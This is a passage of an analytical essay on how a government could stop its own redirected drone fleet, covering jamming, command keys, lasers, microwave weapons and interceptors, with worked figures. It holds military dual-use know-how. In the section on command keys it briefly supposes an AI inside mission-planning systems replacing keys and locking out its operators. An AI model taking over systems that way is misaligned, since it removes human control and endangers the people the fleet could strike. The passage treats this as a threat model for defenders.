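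Later totals are harder to interpret. Trench Art describes an attack by 466 Shaheds and decoys on one night in December 2025. The Ukrainian air force reported shooting down or suppressing 417 of them, almost 90%, but that figure combines the results of guns, missiles, interceptors and jamming.

Small drones near the front were still vulnerable in 2025. One Ukrainian operator told Sweijs and colleagues that his side had lost 15 Mavic reconnaissance quadcopters in a day while facing heavy Russian electronic warfare. Users said that "GPS is dead" in contested areas. But the same study found that fiber-optic drones had drastically reduced the effectiveness of jamming.

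Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, wrote on December 2, 2026, that one electronic "dome" over Kyiv stops Shahed drones from using GPS to hit their targets and another counters those that operators steer by radio. Russia was therefore attacking the city almost at random with drones that guided themselves. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that the attack that day killed at least nine people and injured 49. Beskrestnov's account is one official's judgment and gives no figures for how many drones the domes stopped. If he is right, jamming made the drones less accurate but did not keep them away from the city.

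Jamming can also protect a place without bringing down any drones. Secret showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit installed its equipment, and the later paths went around it. A longer route uses more fuel and shortens a drone's reach. The country as a whole gains less, because some of those drones will have flown over other people instead.

This suggests that jamming still works well against drones that need a signal, but that fewer drones now need one. Its effect on a redirected fleet would depend on which drones the fleet contains. A police force's commercial quadcopters would be easy to jam, but a military's newest long-range attack drones might be almost immune.

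### When the fleet is one's own

Loyal forces would already know which bands their drones use, how wide the signals are and what the drones do when they lose contact. Ukraine has to learn these things about enemy drones from wreckage. If this knowledge lets a crew concentrate its power on 40 megahertz instead of 400, the jammer puts ten times as much power (10 dB) into each megahertz without a bigger generator.

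The secret code would help a jamming crew more. A crew that knows a radio's hopping sequence can follow it from channel to channel and overcome much of the link's resistance to jamming. The military radio described in *Objective 3.10* hops more than 100 times a second, so it stays on each channel for up to 10 milliseconds. The jammer's signal takes 0.03 milliseconds to travel 10 kilometers, which leaves plenty of time to hit each hop. In the earlier example, the jammer would recover most of its 34 dB. Much faster hopping, or a code that spreads the signal without changing channel, would require more precise timing.

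Loyal forces with the command keys could retake the drones, for example by sending an authenticated order to land. A government that holds the keys to a military navigation signal could in principle also forge that signal, which a foreign enemy can't do. But the forgery might also send loyal forces' nearby aircraft and missiles off course if they use the same signal.

These advantages depend on who holds the current keys, and the attacker may hold them too. An AI inside the mission-planning system would already be using the normal keys. It might also be able to replace them and lock out its former operators. An intruder who had reached the key-management system could do the same. If a leader were using the fleet to seize power, the office that issues keys might still obey that leader, leaving officers who refused to take part without any.

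If both sides held valid keys, the drone would receive conflicting orders that were equally authentic. Depending on its software, it might follow the latest message or the one from the highest-ranking sender. If the nearest transmitter prevails, defenders have an advantage around the places they protect. With equal power and antennas, a signal sent from 2 kilometers away reaches the drone 25 times as strong as one sent from 10 kilometers away.

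Armed forces buy drones that can resist a capable enemy's jammers, which also makes the drones harder for their owner to stop. They also test the drones alongside their own jammers so that the two can operate together. A jammer crew may even have instructions to leave certain frequencies clear for friendly drones, and a redirected fleet would use those same frequencies.

A government could deliberately leave a secret weakness in its drones so that loyal forces could always seize them. Writing about police drone-hacking, Stanley argues that no one can keep a vulnerability for good purposes only, and he wants the authorities to report flaws to manufacturers so that they can fix them. His argument applies strongly to a national fleet, where a hidden flaw would be an excellent target for the intruder in the second route to redirection. An AI with access to the source code might also find the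 flaw without help. Remote shutdown built into the fleet's design is a different remedy, but it needs strong authentication because an intruder could target it too.

The speed of a coup may help the defenders. Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary" because the other side develops a countermeasure. That cycle has run for years in Ukraine, but a coup might be over in a day, before the attacker could fit new antennas or cameras to thousands of drones. The attacker could change software faster, so it would be safer for defenders to rely on a weakness in the hardware.

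Defenders also need less certainty to jam a drone than to shoot it down. If a friendly drone heads toward parliament and its crew doesn't answer calls, defenders can jam it and watch. A drone with its factory settings may fly home when it loses its link, and the government has lost little if the drone was loyal. If it keeps coming, the defenders have a better reason to fire. But some loyal drones fly their missions without a link and may keep coming too, and jamming first uses up seconds that a gun crew may need.

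### A fleet that needs its center and one that does not

Suppose first that an attacker continuously steers 30 drones from one operations center to attack ten targets. The center watches the results by video and sends each remaining drone to a target that is still standing. Each drone has a 30% chance of destroying its target. If the center sends the drones one after another, it will destroy about 8.4 targets on average.

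Now suppose the defenders cut the link as the attack begins. If the drones are set to land or return home when they lose contact, the attack stops, though the attacker can use them again if it still holds the base. If instead each drone continues to the last target it received, and there are three drones for each target, the chance of destroying any one target is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The attack then destroys about 6.6 of the ten targets on average. That is nearly two fewer than with coordination, which is a useful reduction but far smaller than stopping the drones would achieve.

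Defenders can target the control center's connections instead of cutting the link at the drones. A single center has a limited number of cables, antennas and satellite accounts, and loyal forces or a private company may be able to disconnect them without building any jammers. Something like this happened to Russia, which had fitted some Shahed drones with terminals for the satellite internet service Starlink. In early February 2026 Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, said that steps to stop Russia from using it had worked. Russia could still link drones through mesh networks, but the leaders of an improvised coup might find it much harder to replace a lost network.

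Slowing a link does less than cutting it. In October 2026, speed restrictions affected the military Starlink service that Ukraine relies on. Ukraine's interception rate against Russian jet-powered drones fell only from 77% to about 74%, according to NV's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). Many things affect that rate, so the restrictions may not explain the whole drop.

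If the attacker loaded new orders into the 30 drones before launch, each already has a route, stored images of the ground and a description of its target. Cutting every link at takeoff would not stop them, because they need no further instructions. The Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for an operator link, so jamming such a link could not have saved the gas station. If the 30 drones rely on satellite navigation, jamming or spoofing it might make them miss, as Beskrestnov describes in Kyiv. That could save a ministry but put the apartment buildings around it in more danger. If the drones navigate by camera, the defenders need something that damages the drone itself, such as a gun, an interceptor or a microwave weapon.

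Stored orders go out of date. Without a link, the center can't redirect a drone when the cabinet moves to another building, and it can't see which targets the fleet has already destroyed. Unless the onboard software can search for people or vehicles, such a fleet is best at hitting targets that haven't moved since the orders were loaded.

An attacker could combine the two designs by steering the drones while the link works and having them carry out stored orders if it fails. What a drone does after losing contact is largely a software setting, so anyone who can rewrite its software could replace "return home" with "continue." Defenders who planned around the original setting would then find that jamming didn't stop the drones. Loyal forces could discover the change early by jamming a few drones over open country before jamming the rest.

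### The cost to loyal forces and emergency services

The jamming equation also applies to ambulance radios. Suppose a paramedic's radio is 5 kilometers from a 25-watt base station and 2 kilometers from a 100-watt jammer on the same frequency, with equal antennas. The jammer's signal is (100 / 25) × (5 / 2)² = 25 times as strong, so the paramedic probably hears nothing from the dispatcher. Stanley writes that massive interference with the radio spectrum is unacceptable in civilian surroundings. A government might accept it for an hour during an armed attack on the capital, even though people most need to call for help then.

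Jamming satellite navigation affects airliners and emergency vehicles, as well as the phone networks and power grids that get precise time from the satellites. In Ukraine, some people's phones have shown false locations during air-raid alerts. If a phone places an emergency caller in the wrong district, an ambulance may take longer to reach her.

A jammer aimed only at military frequencies would spare most civilians, but it would also disrupt loyal units that use those frequencies. Their commanders would lose contact with ground troops and reconnaissance drones, and radio-controlled interceptors might become useless when they were needed. Both sides in Ukraine face this problem. Sweijs and colleagues describe jamming so heavy that Ukrainian forces struggle to maintain their own communications and drone flights, while any transmission risks revealing their location. A powerful jammer is also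 easy to locate, so a redirected fleet could attack it first.

Directional antennas and short bursts reduce the damage jamming does to the government's own communications, and loyal headquarters can avoid it by using a telephone line or fiber-optic cable. Drones in the air don't have that option, so a government that jams the whole band also blocks its own order to land. It should send that order before it starts jamming and repeat it during pauses, but each pause also gives the attacker a few seconds to send commands to its drones.

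## Lasers and high-power microwaves

Lasers and high-power microwave weapons damage the drone itself, so they can stop drones with no radio link to jam, such as those guided by fiber-optic cable or camera. Militaries call both directed-energy weapons. A laser damages one drone at a time, while a microwave weapon sends out radio pulses that can affect every drone in its beam. Both can keep firing as long as they have electricity and stay cool.

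### How a laser brings down a drone

A laser needs a clear line of sight and a tracker that can hold the beam on one part of a moving aircraft. Israel's Iron Beam keeps its beam in place with a thermal imager and adaptive optics, according to Business Standard's *A laser dome* (2026). Adaptive optics usually use a mirror that changes shape many times a second to cancel the blur from turbulent air.

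Suppose that a 30-kilowatt laser makes a spot 10 centimeters wide on a drone with an aluminum skin 2 millimeters thick. The spot covers about 79 square centimeters, so each square centimeter receives about 380 watts. Metal reflects most of this light. If the skin absorbs a fifth of it, about 76 watts per square centimeter go into heat. It takes roughly 525 joules to bring a square centimeter of this skin to its melting point and melt it, so the beam must stay on the spot for

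525 / 76 ≈ 7 seconds

Air rushing past would cool the skin and lengthen this time. But the laser may not have to melt anything. Cook (2026) reports in *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine* that Ukraine's lasers hold on a fixed point until the components inside the drone overheat. A plastic airframe or an exposed battery could also fail sooner than aluminum.

Distance makes a laser slower to work and harder to aim. If the beam's spot widens in proportion to distance, a drone twice as far away receives a quarter of the power on each square centimeter, and the time required rises from seven seconds to 28. At 2 kilometers, an aiming error of 0.003 degrees moves the beam 10 centimeters, which takes it off the spot it was heating.

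Nobody has settled how much power a laser weapon needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites analysts who think that about 100 kilowatts could deal with drones, small boats and rockets, 300 kilowatts with some cruise missiles, and a megawatt with ballistic missiles. But China has reportedly built a road-mobile anti-drone laser that uses a beam of only 30 kilowatts. Cooling also limits the power, because a laser that turns a third of its electricity into light has to get rid of 60 kilowatts of heat for every 30 kilowatts in the beam.

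Rain, fog and smoke also weaken the beam. Fog with a visibility of one kilometer scatters or absorbs at least 95% of the light over that distance, so the seven-second task would take more than two minutes. An attacker who can choose the day could wait for fog. The fog would also hinder drones that navigate by camera, but not those that use satellite navigation to fly to stored coordinates.

### Fifty drones and one beam

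A laser can engage only one drone at a time. A drone flying at 50 meters a second crosses a 2-kilometer engagement zone in 40 seconds, so a laser that spends seven seconds on each target can stop five or six drones in that time. Stopping fifty drones that arrive together would take about nine lasers (50 × 7 / 40 = 8.75), assuming the lasers lose no time between targets and no two pick the same drone. If each change of target takes one second, the defenders need ten.

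The result depends heavily on the time per target. The Israeli startup Esh-Tech advertises a portable laser that makes 30 interceptions a minute (The Jerusalem Post, *Thirty interceptions a minute*). At that rate, one laser could stop 20 drones in 40 seconds, and three could handle all 50. If the drones were twice as fast or the zone half as deep, the seven-second laser would stop only two or three, and the defenders would need about 18 lasers. Both changes are realistic. Ukraine's new Blysk laser reaches about one kilometer, and Cook reports that Russia is using more jet-powered drones, which leave less time to detect them and shoot them down.

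Nine lasers on the roof of one ministry could cover every direction that other buildings don't block. But with a range of 2 kilometers, they would not protect a ministry 5 kilometers away, so an attacker could attack that one instead.

### How microwaves get into the electronics

The wires inside a drone act as unintended antennas. *A Multi-Physics Simulation Framework for High-Power Microwave Counter-Unmanned Aerial System Design* (Jafari and Anbarjafari, 2026) models a weapon that transmits at 2.45 gigahertz, with a wavelength of about 12 centimeters. Wires about half that long pick up the most energy. In this model, a 6-centimeter wire in a field of 300 volts per meter would carry about 45 volts. The thin insulating layer in the transistors that control the motors breaks down at 20 to 40 volts. Pulses can also enter through parts that must stay open to the outside, such as a satellite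 navigation antenna.

One pulse can stop many drones because the beam is wide. The model weapon's 60-centimeter dish makes a beam about 14 degrees wide, which spans 7.5 meters at a distance of 30 meters and would span 250 meters at one kilometer. The weapon doesn't have to divide its time among the drones inside the beam, and it can track them much less precisely than a laser must. But a wider beam spreads the same power over a larger area, so each drone gets less of it.

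The electric field in the middle of the beam, in volts per meter, is approximately

*E* = √(30 × *P* × *G*) / *R*

where *P* is the transmitter's power in watts, *G* the antenna's gain and *R* the distance in meters. The model weapon has a power of 25,000 watts and a gain of about 132, which gives roughly 500 volts per meter at 20 meters and 250 at 40. The field halves when the distance doubles.

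Shielding the electronics therefore shortens the weapon's range. A metal box or braided cable that provides 20 dB of shielding lets through a hundredth of the power, or a tenth of the field, so the weapon has to be ten times closer to produce the same field inside. If it could stop an unshielded drone at one kilometer, it could stop the shielded one at 100 meters, or at 10 meters with 40 dB of shielding. Restoring the full range against 20 dB of shielding would take 100 times the power.

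Real boxes leak through seams, vents and cable openings, so a drone maker must build them carefully to get the full 20 dB of shielding. A defender can also make up for shielding by bringing the transmitter closer. Lockheed Martin has put a microwave weapon on a reusable interceptor drone that it says can disable more than 50 drones in one mission, according to UAS Magazine's *Lockheed Martin unveils reusable high-power microwave drone interceptor at Farnborough*. Moving a transmitter from 500 meters to 50 meters from its target increases the field tenfold, which offsets 20 dB of shielding, but only with the same power and antenna, which a small drone probably can't carry.

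### Two estimates of the odds

Jafari and Anbarjafari simulated 10,000 engagements at each distance, randomly varying the power, the aim, the drone's orientation and the toughness of its parts. The 25-kilowatt weapon stopped 51% of drones at 20 meters and 13% at 40 meters. A simpler calculation that ignored the random losses gave 83% and 20%. They calculate that a second version, which delivers 500 kilowatts in short pulses, would stop 90% of drones at 88 meters.

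The margins of error on the first two figures are about one percentage point, but they cover only the randomness in the simulation. The definition of a stopped drone is a larger source of uncertainty. The paper's formula treats a drone as stopped if any of five parts fails: the satellite navigation receiver, the camera, the flight controller, the motor controllers or the battery electronics. Its sample simulation code counts only the motor controllers. In the average field that the simulated drones received at 40 meters, the five-part formula gives about a 72% chance of stopping a drone, rather than 13%.

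A drone that navigates by camera can keep flying without satellite navigation, so the true figure for it may lie in between. Leaving the satellite navigation receiver out of the formula lowers the odds to about 42%.

*Uncertainty-Aware Performance Modeling of High-Power Microwave Counter-UAV Engagements* (Khalil, Wang and Choi, 2025) shows the effect of toughness more clearly. It models a weapon that fires 1,000 pulses a second at a drone one kilometer away. Each pulse has about a 40% chance of working against a vulnerable drone, so success is nearly certain within a tenth of a second. If the drone is hardened to withstand ten times as much energy, the chance falls to about 0.02% per pulse, or about 20% after one second.

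Even that 20% may be too high, because it is calculated as if each pulse had an independent chance of working. If a drone survives the first hundred pulses because its wires are short and its casing is well sealed, the next hundred will probably fail for the same reason. Khalil and colleagues acknowledge that their formula would be too optimistic if the results of the pulses were correlated.

Their absolute figures are also hard to believe. Each pulse in the model carries 0.1 joules when it leaves the antenna, and the vulnerable drone's threshold is 0.01 joules. But according to the model's own equation for how the beam spreads, the energy that reaches a drone one kilometer away is roughly a million times below that threshold. The general pattern is still credible: a moderate increase in a drone's toughness can mean that an attack that was almost certain to work will probably fail. Neither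 paper tested its predictions on real drones.

### Staged tests

The best-known microwave test took place on August 26, 2025, at Camp Atterbury in Indiana. Epirus (2025) reported that its Leonidas weapon disabled all 61 drones flown against it, 49 of them with a single pulse. The 49 were of two types, and Overt Defense's *Epirus Leonidas System Disables 49-Drone Swarm in Successful Test* (2025) describes them as small quadcopters similar to commercial ones.

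Epirus first staged four smaller engagements. Leonidas stopped two groups of three drones coming from opposite directions, then three drones at different distances with one shot. It also dropped a single drone inside a chosen safe zone. In another, two drones flew close together, and an audience member picked the one on the right. Leonidas brought it down and left the other flying.

Because 49 of the 61 drones received the same pulse, the test was closer to seven trials than 61. A perfect score in 61 independent trials would suggest a failure rate below about 5%, but seven trials are too few to support that estimate. Epirus chose the targets, set the distances within the site's safety limits and arranged the event for spectators. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Epirus’ Leonidas defeats 49-drone swarm with one electromagnetic burst*, Axios said it was the only news outlet invited. The test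 is good evidence that one pulse can bring down dozens of unshielded quadcopters at short range, but it provides little evidence about the effect on a shielded drone a kilometer away. Epirus used its 2022 hardware and expects its newer version to have more than twice the range.

Britain has run similar trials. In April 2025, its Ministry of Defence announced that soldiers using a radio-frequency weapon had brought down two swarms in a single engagement, and that the weapon had stopped more than 100 drones across all its trials. The ministry said the weapon had a range of up to one kilometer and cost about 10 pence a shot. It was a demonstrator and was not in service with the army.

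Britain's DragonFire laser is closer to service. The Ministry of Defence said in November 2025 that DragonFire had shot down drones flying at up to 650 kilometers an hour at a range in the Hebrides, and it ordered the laser for Royal Navy destroyers, starting in 2027. A drone at that speed would cross the 2-kilometer zone in 11 seconds, which leaves time for one seven-second engagement.

*Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (Lopez, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that a system "autonomously cued, targeted and eliminated" many incoming threats in a June test in New Mexico. Hegseth said the targets included drones and cruise missiles but did not say how many. In August, Brigadier General Matt Ross, who runs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said that the science works but that the military still has to learn how to use these weapons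 in practice, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military to host directed energy ‘shoot-off’ amid governmentwide counter-drone push*.

### Lasers in combat

Lasers have a short combat record. Israel used several versions of its laser to shoot down about 40 Hezbollah drones in the fall of 2024, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*. It is not clear how many engagements failed or whether the lasers ever faced several drones at once.

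Lopez reports that on August 25, 2026, US soldiers on the Mexican border used an Army laser in a real operation to stop three drones that they believed belonged to cartels. The commander described the drones' mission as surveillance, so the operation did not test the laser against drones attacking it.

In November 2026, Ukraine's Blysk laser destroyed a jet-powered version of the Shahed near an infrastructure site, presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov announced. Cook reports that the military had started using the laser only that month. Israel had shot down drones with a laser in combat two years earlier, so the headline's "world first" can't mean the first such kill. A jet-powered attack drone is a much harder target than a small quadcopter, but one success isn't enough to establish the laser's success rate.

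Iron Beam has had a slower start than Israel's announcements suggested. The Defense Ministry said in September 2025 that the system was operational, and the military received the first one that December. During the war with Iran in early 2026, the military acknowledged it was not using the laser regularly, and the air force later said it would need 14 batteries to make a significant difference. In August, a senior defense official said the only Iron Beam delivered so far was still not operational (Zomer, 2026, *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline*). The ministry had not ordered any more.

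The Jerusalem Post, by contrast, reported in November that Israel was making strong progress in building more units. The two accounts may be compatible, since Zomer writes that the manufacturer, Rafael, was still producing the system. Israel intends Iron Beam to work with other defenses, and by the start of July had tested it with the Iron Dome missile system, a combination meant to help shoot down large swarms (Greenberg, 2026, *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses*).

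### Against one's own drones

A laser or microwave pulse would work about as well on a redirected drone as on an identical enemy one, and an attacker who has only software access can't add shielding.

The state's drones may already have shielding. Armed forces often buy equipment that meets two US standards for electromagnetic hardening. MIL-STD-461 sets tests for individual pieces of equipment, and MIL-STD-464 sets requirements for the complete aircraft, ship or vehicle. The standards are mainly meant to keep electronics working near powerful radars and radios. Under MIL-STD-461, equipment on the outside of an aircraft commonly has to work in fields of up to 200 volts per meter. The 500-kilowatt weapon in Jafari and Anbarjafari's model produces about 1,100 volts per meter at 40 meters, and its field falls to 200 volts per meter at about 220 meters. Beyond that distance, the drone would face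 fields no stronger than those in the test. The comparison is rough, because a weapon's pulses differ from the test signal. MIL-STD-464 also includes a requirement for surviving microwave weapons, but it applies only if the buyer asks for it.

So the results against commercial-style quadcopters may not carry over to a large military drone, though they may apply quite well to most of the fleet. The Pentagon plans to buy hundreds of thousands of drones as soon as 2027, according to Lopez, and an official describes the future as "mass attritable drones", meaning ones cheap enough to lose. Makers have good reason to leave out heavy shielding to keep the price down. If they do, microwave weapons would be most useful against the small, cheap drones that are most numerous, and other weapons would be needed for the hardened ones.

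Loyal forces could also test each model of their own drones against a microwave weapon in advance and record the distance, frequency and pulse length at which it fails. They know where the fuel, battery and warhead are, so they can tell a laser crew where to aim. However, an attacker inside the military's networks might read the same test results and send the toughest models first. Also, a military that expects to use microwave weapons near its own drones has a reason to harden those drones against them.

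Large drones and missiles are harder to burn because their structures are thicker. Some armed drones can also release missiles from several kilometers away, well outside the Blysk's range. The Congressional Research Service's 300-kilowatt figure applies only to cruise missiles that fly across the laser's field of view, but a laser next to the building it protects would mostly face missiles coming straight at it.

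Lasers have an advantage when loyal drones share the airspace, because a laser damages only what it points at. A wide microwave beam would hit every drone in it. Leonidas's selective shot suggests that a narrower beam can hit one drone and spare its neighbor, at least in a demonstration with two drones. Epirus' *Leonidas Family Product Brief* (2024) also advertises software-controlled safe zones to protect friendly personnel. A microwave weapon could still be awkward to use in a city. Jafari and Anbarjafari calculate that the public would have to stay 161 meters from their 25-kilowatt weapon, along the line of the beam, to keep within guidelines for prolonged exposure. Its 90% kill range is about 18 meters. A government under attack might reasonably accept brief exposures above the guideline.

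### How many there are, and where

Few of these weapons exist. According to DiMascio and Feickert's *Department of Defense Directed Energy Weapons*, the United States put its first operational directed-energy weapon on the USS *Ponce* in 2014, after canceling earlier programs. Yet in January 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no directed-energy "program of record", the Pentagon's term for a program with its own established place in the budget. In July 2025 Epirus announced a US Army contract worth about $43.6 million that included two second-generation microwave systems. Aviation Week's *USMC Orders New Epirus High-Power Microwave Counter-UAS System* reports that the Marine Corps has since ordered a vehicle-mounted one.

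In October 2026, the Pentagon chose three lasers and the Leonidas microwave weapon for a year-long trial at bases inside the United States. Scanlon (2026) notes in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* that the announcement did not specify how many of each the military would field, or where. Officials named five bases in May, in Arizona, Texas, Washington State, North Dakota and Missouri. In August, Ross listed four bases, which only partly matched the May list.

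Safety rules had been one obstacle to domestic laser use. After the laser incidents near El Paso and Fort Hancock closed Texas airspace in February, the task force and other agencies tested an Army laser in New Mexico, according to DefenseScoop (2026). *Pentagon Selects Four Directed-Energy Systems for Counter-Drone Pilot Program* (2026) reports that the aviation regulator concluded from a live-fire demonstration there that the laser posed minimal risk to air traffic.

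Covering a whole country would take many more lasers. Iron Beam's planned range of about 10 kilometers would let each one cover a circle of about 314 square kilometers. Even with no overlap between circles, matching Israel's area would take about 70 lasers, and matching that of the contiguous United States would take more than 25,000. Each circle would have only one laser, which could stop only a few drones at a time.

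To survive a coup, however, a government might need to protect only a few dozen places, such as the legislature, the main ministries, military headquarters and broadcasters. At Ross's example price of $6 million per system, nine lasers would cost $54 million per site. The Pentagon's new Joint Laser Weapon System program started with $86 million and has a ceiling of $847 million, which would buy about 141 lasers, enough for 15 sites. A rich country could afford that over several years, but the lasers would do little in fog.

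None of the bases officials have named for the American trial is near Washington, D.C. One of the chosen lasers comes on a pallet, so soldiers could move it by truck or plane. But Whiteman Air Force Base, in Missouri, is about 1,500 kilometers from the capital, so a laser trucked from there when the first drone struck would probably arrive the next day.

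## Interceptor drones and guns

Lasers are still scarce, but interceptor drones, which ram an attacking drone or explode beside it, exist in large numbers. Ukrainian units received more than 1,500 a day in December 2025 and January 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Military units receive over 1,500 anti-Shahed drones daily*. Guns, guided rockets and missiles can also destroy drones, but in smaller numbers, over a shorter distance or at a higher price. Like lasers, all of these weapons work against drones that have no radio link or have shielded electronics.

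### From radar cue to collision

Radars and acoustic sensors on the ground find the target drone, then the crew launches the interceptor and flies it to where its camera can see the target. According to a March 2026 article on the defense news site C4ISRNET, the commander of drone operations in a Ukrainian National Guard unit, call sign "Phoenix", told Military Times that the main thing his crews lacked was better radar.

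The interceptor then has to catch up. The Sting, a Ukrainian quadcopter, can fly at just over 300 kilometers an hour and reach targets about 25 kilometers away. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at up to 185 kilometers an hour, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. That gives the Sting a speed margin of 115 kilometers an hour. If the Shahed is 5 kilometers ahead when the chase begins, the Sting catches it after

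5 / (300 − 185) hours ≈ 2.6 minutes

and has flown 13 kilometers, about half its range. A pilot who misses can turn around and try again.

Russia's newer jet-powered Shaheds, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, reach 500 and 600 kilometers an hour. A Sting is too slow to chase them, so its crew has to launch early and meet them from the front or side. The Sting needs two minutes to reach a meeting point 10 kilometers from the launch site. A propeller-driven Shahed covers about 6 kilometers in that time and a Geran-4 covers 17, so the crew needs nearly three times as much warning distance. The pilot also gets only one pass. In a head-on approach at a combined 800 kilometers an hour, the last kilometer takes 4.5 seconds.

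Faster interceptors help but don't solve the whole problem. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia's jet drones fly near 600 km/h now*, reports that when both aircraft move at the same speed, the pilot can barely tell them apart. Eight Ukrainian firms said in the winter of 2025–26 that their interceptors were ready for jets, but Mukhina (2026), in *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*, reports that combat proved them wrong.

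Software could steer the last few seconds better than a person. Phoenix said his pilots mostly flew by hand because the AI features sometimes failed. But Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Ukraine's defense technology incubator Brave1, said in May in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* that crews mostly supervise the software, because waiting for a human decision makes a hit less likely. He said crews can still arm, disarm or cancel an attack. Phoenix was describing one unit two months earlier, which may explain the difference.

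In *Project SCOUT*, Yousuf, Cai and colleagues (2026) built an interceptor that needs no ground link. A small onboard computer finds the intruder in each camera image and steers to keep it in the center. In a test flight, it had a valid detection in 92.2% of frames. But the interceptor moved only sideways, up and down to block a small commercial quadcopter. It processed 48 frames a second, and in the head-on approach above, the target would come 4.6 meters closer between frames. On December 8, 2026, Ukraine announced that an AI-guided interceptor had hit a Geran-5 head-on, as Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026) reports. This shows that a head-on interception is possible, though one hit is little evidence of how often it would work.

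At the end, the interceptor either rams the target or sets off a small explosive charge close to it, which allows for a slight steering error. Russia has responded by fitting some Shaheds with rear-facing infrared lights to blind the interceptor's camera, and a few with air-to-air missiles.

Crews may send several interceptors at one target because any single attempt can easily fail. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) reports a mission success rate above 60%. If each attempt independently had a 60% chance of success, two interceptors would stop 84% of targets and three would stop about 94%. Three interceptors cost roughly $9,000, far less than the $35,000 or more that Russia spends on a Shahed.

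The real rate per flight may be much lower. In February 2026, Ukrainian interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed just over 1,500 drones, or one for every 4.2 flights. A "mission" in the council's figure might include several flights or leave out those in which the pilot never found the target. At 24% per flight, the defenders would need 11 interceptors to have a 95% chance of stopping one drone, assuming the attempts are independent. They are not, since fog or jamming that defeats the first interceptor will probably defeat the next.

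### Guns, rockets and missiles

The table compares the main alternatives. Drone and missile prices come from Ukrainian officials and the American trade press. The ranges for guns, rockets and large missiles are round figures for common models.

| Effector | Cost of one shot | Reach | Time before the next shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy machine gun | A few dollars a round | 1–2 km | None, until the belt runs out |
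| Interceptor drone (Sting) | $2,300–3,000 | 25 km | As long as it takes to launch another |
| Guided rocket or small missile | $20,000–30,000 | Several km | Seconds, until the launcher is empty |
| NASAMS missile | Just over $1 million | Tens of km | Seconds, for the six in a launcher |
| Patriot missile | $3–5 million | Tens of km or more | Seconds, then half an hour or more to reload |

Machine guns are cheap and quick to reload, but they can only hit drones that fly within range. Ukraine's mobile fire teams, which carry machine guns on trucks, did well while Shaheds flew below about one kilometer, according to the 7th Air Assault Corps' *50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps' Area of Responsibility* (2025). *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that jet-powered drones have cut these teams' reaction time from about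 a minute to as little as six seconds. A drone flying 3.2 times as fast would still leave about 19 seconds, so the crews must also be spotting the jets later or have a smaller part of the sky within reach. In *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (Kullab and Yurchuk, 2026), an air-defense crew near Kyiv says that jets fly too high to hit accurately even when they pass directly overhead.

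Automated turrets have done better. Ukraine had hundreds of large-caliber turrets by October 2026, and its defense minister considered them effective against jet-powered drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Can Hit 600 KM/H*.

Ukrainian F-16 pilots also use the fighter's 20-millimeter cannon against drones. It fires 6,000 rounds a minute, and continuous fire would empty it in about five seconds. American pilots learn to fire half-second bursts, but Ukrainians have cut theirs to a third of a second, according to a report in The Atlantic summarized in *Українські пілоти перетворили F-16 на головний інструмент проти реактивних дронів РФ* (2026). The shorter bursts let a pilot fire 15 times per flight instead of 10 before landing to rearm.

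Missiles can intercept nearly any drone, but they are expensive. C4ISRNET calculates that a Patriot missile costs about 85 times as much as the Shahed it is used against. In a war that lasts years, that ratio determines which side runs out first. It would matter less during a coup, because a government fighting for its survival would spend $3 million to stop a drone from reaching the cabinet room. The government would instead be limited by the number of loaded missiles near the capital, and the price affects how many it buys beforehand.

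### Ukraine's record in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine has used interceptor drones far more than any other country, so its record is the best evidence of what they can do. Most of the figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to present their defenses favorably and do not always count the same things.

Ukraine produced 100,000 interceptors in 2025, an average of about 270 a day, according to its security council. In December and January, units received 1,500 a day. By May, Hrytseniuk said that industry could make more than 2,000 a day. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* reports that a defense ministry adviser put the average price at up to $3,000 and said that one model, the P1-Sun, had shot down more than 3,000 Shaheds since the start of 2026.

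The share of shootdowns credited to interceptors rose quickly. Ukraine's air force said in February 2026 that interceptors accounted for 30% of the drones destroyed across the country (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). Around Kyiv, they accounted for more than 70% of the Shaheds destroyed that month, according to Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief (Ukrinform, *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*). In May, Hrytseniuk said that interceptors destroyed most Shaheds.

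The totals are harder to compare. Syrskyi said interceptors destroyed more than 2,300 aerial targets in March (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine boosts drone interception rate by 55%, army chief says*, 2026), while the defense minister gave a figure of 33,000 for the same month (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March*, 2026). The larger figure covers drones "of various types" and probably includes small quadcopters at the front. Syrskyi's April total of more than 2,100 includes drones shot down by helicopters (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ukraine's "small" air defence downs over 2,100 Russian assets in one month*, 2026). He also said Ukraine's drone forces "shoot down and jam" more than half of Russian drones, but that figure combines the two methods, so it can't be used to count interceptor hits.

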